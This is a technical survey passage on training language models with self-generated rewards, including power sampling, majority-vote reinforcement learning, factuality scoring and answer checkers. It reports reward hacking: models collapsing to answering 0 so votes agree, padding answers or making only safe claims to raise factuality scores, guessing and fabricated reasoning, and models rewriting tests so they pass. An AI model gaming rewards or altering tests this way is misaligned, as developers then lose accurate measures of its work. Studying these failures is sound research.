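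Sharpening a model's output distribution helps only if the more probable responses are more often correct. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) includes an extreme case where it does not help, a network with random parameters. Power sampling raised the average log-probability of the network's tokens from −13.4 to −12.4, but the network solved no problems with or without it.

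The original model must also produce its most probable response often enough for training to find it. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient,

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right],$$

where *y*\*(*x*) is the mode for prompt *x*. For a single prompt, this is the average number of samples needed to draw the mode once. If a solution has 200 tokens and each has a probability of 95%, that number is about 28,500. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and reads off their probabilities needs a number of samples proportional to this coefficient. The requirement is much weaker if a response close to the mode is good enough. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unlikely responses can also avoid it for some classes of model.

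To test the idea, Huang and colleagues drew 50 responses to each prompt, kept the most probable one, and fine-tuned the model on the responses they kept. Compared with greedy decoding from the original model, accuracy rose by 19% for Phi3.5-Mini on competition mathematics, by 12% on a logic test and by 2% on school mathematics. For Mistral-7B on competition mathematics, it rose by 9%, give or take 6. These relative gains present the method somewhat favourably, because the researchers chose combinations of model and task that had looked promising and reported the best checkpoint from each run.

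Choosing the most probable of several responses did not always help. With weak models, probability was a poor guide to accuracy. In other cases, such as GPT-3.5 on school mathematics, choosing by probability favoured short responses that left out the reasoning.

### Distilling the power distribution

To avoid the extra compute of power sampling on every question, Tomihari and Sato run the sampler once, on 500 training problems, and fine-tune the model on the solutions. At a temperature of 0.25, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 72.2% of MATH500 problems. The original model solved about as many with power sampling (71.4%) and slightly fewer with ordinary sampling at the same temperature (68.3%).

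*Sharpen Without Search*, from October 2026, has the model write its own training examples as it learns. It writes 16 solutions at once with Power-SMC, and a frozen copy of the original model scores them. The model then trains on the finished solutions, with more weight on those the power distribution favours. The method needs questions but not their answers. The table shows MATH500 accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. "Ordinary distillation" trains the model to match the original's next-token probabilities at a temperature of 0.25.

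| Training | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 70.1% |
| Ordinary distillation | 62.3% | 68.3% |
| Power distillation | 73.3% | 78.5% |

Lowering the temperature of the untrained model adds almost 20 points, so the 8-point gain at the lower temperature measures the effect of training better than the 23-point gain at a temperature of 1. Two further runs scored slightly higher.

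Unlike Talwar and colleagues' training of the Qwen2.5-7B base model, this training did not collapse into very short answers. One likely reason is that it does not aim at the exact power distribution. The sampler adjusts the scores of finished solutions so that stopping early brings no advantage. An optional second term in the loss also keeps the next-token probabilities close to those of the original model at a low temperature. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 3.25 points on MATH500 with that term and lost 4.75 without it.

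*Sharpen Without Search* also compares the method with GRPO, which rewards verified answers. After 300 training steps starting from Qwen3-8B-Base, power distillation scored about four points higher than GRPO on both MATH500 and GSM8K. Each difference was less than two standard errors, and both runs were short. In 39% of the groups that GRPO sampled, every answer got the same reward, so those groups provided no training signal.

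The method also raised the MATH500 score of DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, which had already been trained on verified answers, from 47.1% to 51.5%. Lowering the model's temperature had no effect, but Xiao and colleagues had measured an eight-point loss from a low temperature with the same model and benchmark, so the effect of temperature seems to depend on details of the test.

### Rewards for confidence

Other methods reward confidence at each token. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, list several. One is negative entropy, which is highest when the model puts all its probability on one next token. Another is self-certainty, the average KL divergence from a uniform distribution *U* over the vocabulary to the model's next-token distribution:

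$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

The two behave differently near certainty, as a vocabulary of two tokens shows.

| Next-token probabilities | Negative entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | −0.33 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | −0.06 | 1.61 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | −0.01 | 2.76 |

Negative entropy cannot rise above zero, so a model that is already confident can gain little more reward from it. Self-certainty has no upper limit, so it keeps rewarding the model for making unlikely tokens even less likely. Neither measure depends on whether the preferred token is correct.

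Averaging over tokens also changes which bad outputs score well. A solution of 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.3 has a total of −30. If the model adds 100 tokens of predictable filler at −0.01 each, the total falls to −31 but the average rises to −0.155. A reward based on the total therefore favours stopping early, while one based on the average favours padding and repetition.

Talwar and colleagues cite early work by Zhao and others in which training on self-certainty matched training on verified answers, at least on the kind of problem used in training. But He and colleagues found that accuracy rose and then fell with every reward of this type they tested, and that the methods differed only in when accuracy collapsed. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports the same pattern for three methods on two sets of mathematics problems. The entropy and majority-vote rewards quickly reached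 their maximum, whereas the reward rose gradually when the model trained on correct answers.

### Majority votes as the answer key

Zuo and others introduced another method, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), in 2025. The model writes several solutions to a question, and each solution receives a reward of 1 if it ends in the most common answer and 0 otherwise. The model thus learns to give in one attempt the answer it would have given most often over many.

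Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 40% and the right one 35%. If the wrong answer wins the vote and β is 0.25, the optimal tuned model multiplies the wrong answer's odds by *e*⁴, or about 55. Its probability rises to 97%, and the right answer's falls to under 2%. A right answer that started at 40% and won the vote would also rise to 97%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a reward of this kind drives the probability of the model's most probable answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

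After training on majority votes, accuracy can end up far below the level that voting gave before training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows two solutions from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. In one, the model had to find how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 g of water to reach a given concentration. It correctly worked out 68.4 g, then gave 0 as its final answer. In the other, it derived the correct formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Every solution to each question ended in 0, so they all matched the majority vote and earned the full reward of 1.0.

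*Co-rewarding* reports the same behaviour. Accuracy with majority voting rose briefly and then fell almost to zero, and the model answered 0 after correct reasoning steps. Sharpening each question separately cannot easily explain this, because 0 was probably not the most common answer to these questions at the start. But the model uses the same parameters for all questions, and giving one answer to everything is a simple way to make every vote unanimous.

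Agreement can also rise without such an obvious failure. *From the Inside Out* (2026) tracked Qwen2.5-7B as it trained on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The share of solutions that agreed with the majority rose much faster than when the model trained on the correct answers, but accuracy did not improve to match.

*Co-rewarding* rephrases each question and rewards answers to each version that match the majority answer to the other, which kept training stable in its experiments. A model that answered 0 to everything would still earn the full reward, so rephrasing probably makes that shortcut harder to learn without removing it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes another safeguard, TTRL-Guard, which intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the vote. According to the same paper, such methods reduce the problem but still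 depend on the model's own answers.

### What predicts improvement or collapse

He and colleagues argue that all these rewards sharpen the model's original distribution, so they help when the model is already confident in the right answers and fail when it is confident in wrong ones. In their experiments, the timing of training collapse depended more on how well the model's initial confidence matched correctness than on engineering choices. They propose using this timing as a test, since a model that trains on its own rewards for more steps before collapsing should gain more from later training on verified answers.

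Lowering the temperature is a test that takes less compute, because it requires no training. In *Sharpen Without Search*, a low temperature added 19.9 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which did best when trained towards the power distribution without the second loss term. It added only 0.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which lost accuracy without that term. Two models are not much evidence, but one would expect this pattern if the Qwen model still had a lot to gain from sharpening and the Llama model did not.

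Whether training collapses also depends on the size of the training set. He et al. found that training on a small set of questions avoided collapse, even when the model's initial majority answer was wrong on all of them. They also report that training on wrong majority votes can improve reasoning.

A wrong majority vote still grades many answers correctly. Suppose five of 16 solutions share a wrong answer, three are right, and the other eight give eight different wrong answers. The vote wrongly rewards five solutions and wrongly rejects three, but it correctly rejects eight. *From the Inside Out* reports that Zuo and others call this kind of case a "lucky hit" and see it as useful training against errors, but it disagrees and blames such cases for models settling too quickly on one answer. The two effects can occur together, since the model in this example learns to avoid the eight different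 wrong answers but also to repeat the shared one.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026) calls it an open question when such training works. It examines whether the errors in the votes across a whole batch of questions have something in common. Wrong votes on different questions should partly cancel out if they push the model's parameters in unrelated directions, but they add up if they all push the same way, as they would once the answer 0 starts winning votes.

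### Gains from rewards unrelated to correctness

Some models improve even when the reward is a poor measure of correctness. Talwar and colleagues cite work by Shao and others in which mathematical reasoning improved under rewards that were only weakly, or even negatively, related to correctness. Tomihari and Sato cite the same work for gains from random rewards. In a separate study by Yiping Wang and others, training on a single example produced most of the gains usually credited to training on thousands of examples.

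A random reward contains no information about which answers are good. On average it is the same for every answer, so the factor *e*<sup>*r*/β</sup> is also the same, and the tuned model that maximises the training objective is the original model. If the reward favours wrong answers, the model that maximises the objective is worse than the original. Any improvement from either reward must therefore come from another effect of training.

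Sharpening is one possible explanation for gains from rewards unrelated to correctness. Andre He, Daniel Fried and Sean Welleck found in 2025 that GRPO tends to reinforce solutions that the model already finds probable. If this also happens with random rewards, a model with much to gain from sharpening would improve whatever the reward was. Qwen2.5-Math-7B fits this description. *Sharpen Without Search* notes that it improves under many training signals, including ones unrelated to correctness, and therefore treats results on other model families as equally important evidence. Another possible explanation is that some models saw the test problems in pretraining. Tomihari and Sato say they cannot fully rule this out for the models they used.

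Researchers disagree about what this implies for reinforcement learning in general. Yang Yue and others found that models trained on verified answers do better than the original model with one attempt at a problem, but that the original can overtake them when both get many attempts. On this view, training mostly makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach. Mingjie Liu and others found that longer training can beat the original model even with many attempts, which suggests that training can also add new ones.

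The random-reward results do not settle this dispute, because a good reward might still improve a model more than a random one does. But they cast doubt on studies that test a new reward on only one model. Such a study needs to compare the new reward with a random one, or at least with the original model sampled at a lower temperature.

### Scoring the claims in a long answer

To reward truth, a developer has to compare the answer with something outside the model. For long answers, developers commonly have one model split the text into short claims and another check each claim against an encyclopedia or search results. "Ada Lovelace was born in London in 1815", for example, contains one claim about the place and one about the year. The factuality score is the share of claims that the source supports.

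This score measures precision but ignores how much the answer says. If claim *i* has a probability *p<sub>i</sub>* of being supported, the expected score is the average of the *p<sub>i</sub>*. Adding a claim that is 90% likely to be supported lowers the expected score of an answer whose other claims average 95%. An answer containing only the safest available claim has the highest expected score. A model can therefore raise its score by saying less, or by replacing names and dates with claims that are almost certainly true, such as that a famous chemist worked in a laboratory.

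A developer can add a reward for detail, such as 0.2 × log(1 + *S*), where *S* is the number of supported claims. This reduces the incentive to give short answers but not the incentive to make easy claims. The developer can also add a reward for relevance, here 0.5 points if the answer addresses the question, to discourage easy claims that are off the subject. The table compares four hypothetical answers.

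| Answer | Supported claims | Precision | With detail | With detail and relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and safe | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 1.28 | 1.78 |
| Detailed, a few errors | 17 of 20 | 0.85 | 1.43 | 1.93 |
| Very long, many errors | 24 of 40 | 0.60 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| True but off the subject | 20 of 20 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 1.61 |

With precision alone, the short answer and the irrelevant one tie for first. Adding the detail term puts the irrelevant answer alone in first place. Only the full reward ranks the detailed answer to the question first, but this result depends on the weights. If the weight on detail is 1 instead of 0.2, the very long answer, which has 16 unsupported claims, comes first.

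The relevance term requires another model to judge whether an answer addresses the question, because a program cannot easily decide this. Training can exploit that model's errors, as it can those of any other reward model.

Alternatively, the score can add a point for each supported claim and subtract a penalty for each unsupported one. The threshold rule for abstention applies to each claim separately, so a claim raises the expected score only if it is likely enough to be supported. This stops the model from cutting good claims to keep its average high, but it still rewards padding with obvious truths.

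Checking claims one at a time has two further weaknesses. A true claim that is missing from the source counts as unsupported, which favours answers about well-documented subjects. An answer can also mislead even if every claim in it is true. If a text mentions a patient's vaccination and then an unrelated illness a week later, both claims pass, but readers may conclude that one caused the other.

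### Checkers for mathematics and code

Mathematics problems often have a single correct answer, which a program can compare with the model's. For code, a program can run tests. Rewards based on these checks measure accuracy more directly than confidence or agreement does, because they do not depend on how much probability the model gives an answer. A wrong answer scores zero even if every sample agrees on it.

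Wang and colleagues point out that such checkers score only the result, not how the model reached it. A valid proof and a fabricated argument get the same reward if they end in the same answer, so training can also reinforce guessing and invented reasoning.

This matters more when answers are easy to guess. Suppose a model answers 30% of questions correctly through sound reasoning and guesses blindly on the rest. If each question has four options, it will guess right on another 17.5%, so 37% of the rewards go to guesses. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, as in AIME, about 0.2% do. Real guesses are right more often than blind ones because models favor common answers, so the real shares should be at least this high.

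A program can pass every test and still fail on other inputs, as happened when Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing only the two easiest tests. Models that can edit files can also rewrite the tests. Wang and colleagues class this as a separate and more serious kind of failure, because the model changes the measurement instead of its answer.

Checkers also require an answer key or a set of tests, which somebody has to write. He et al. look for rewards that don't require this work or rely on the model's confidence. Some tasks are hard to solve but easy to check, such as combining four given numbers to make 24. In their preliminary experiments, a model that learned from checking its own solutions kept improving without the usual collapse.

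They also describe methods that take the reward from ordinary text. A model reasons about a passage, predicts how it continues, and earns a reward if the prediction is right. Such text is practically unlimited, and the model cannot change it to suit its answers. But the reward again measures how well the model predicts what people write, including their misconceptions.
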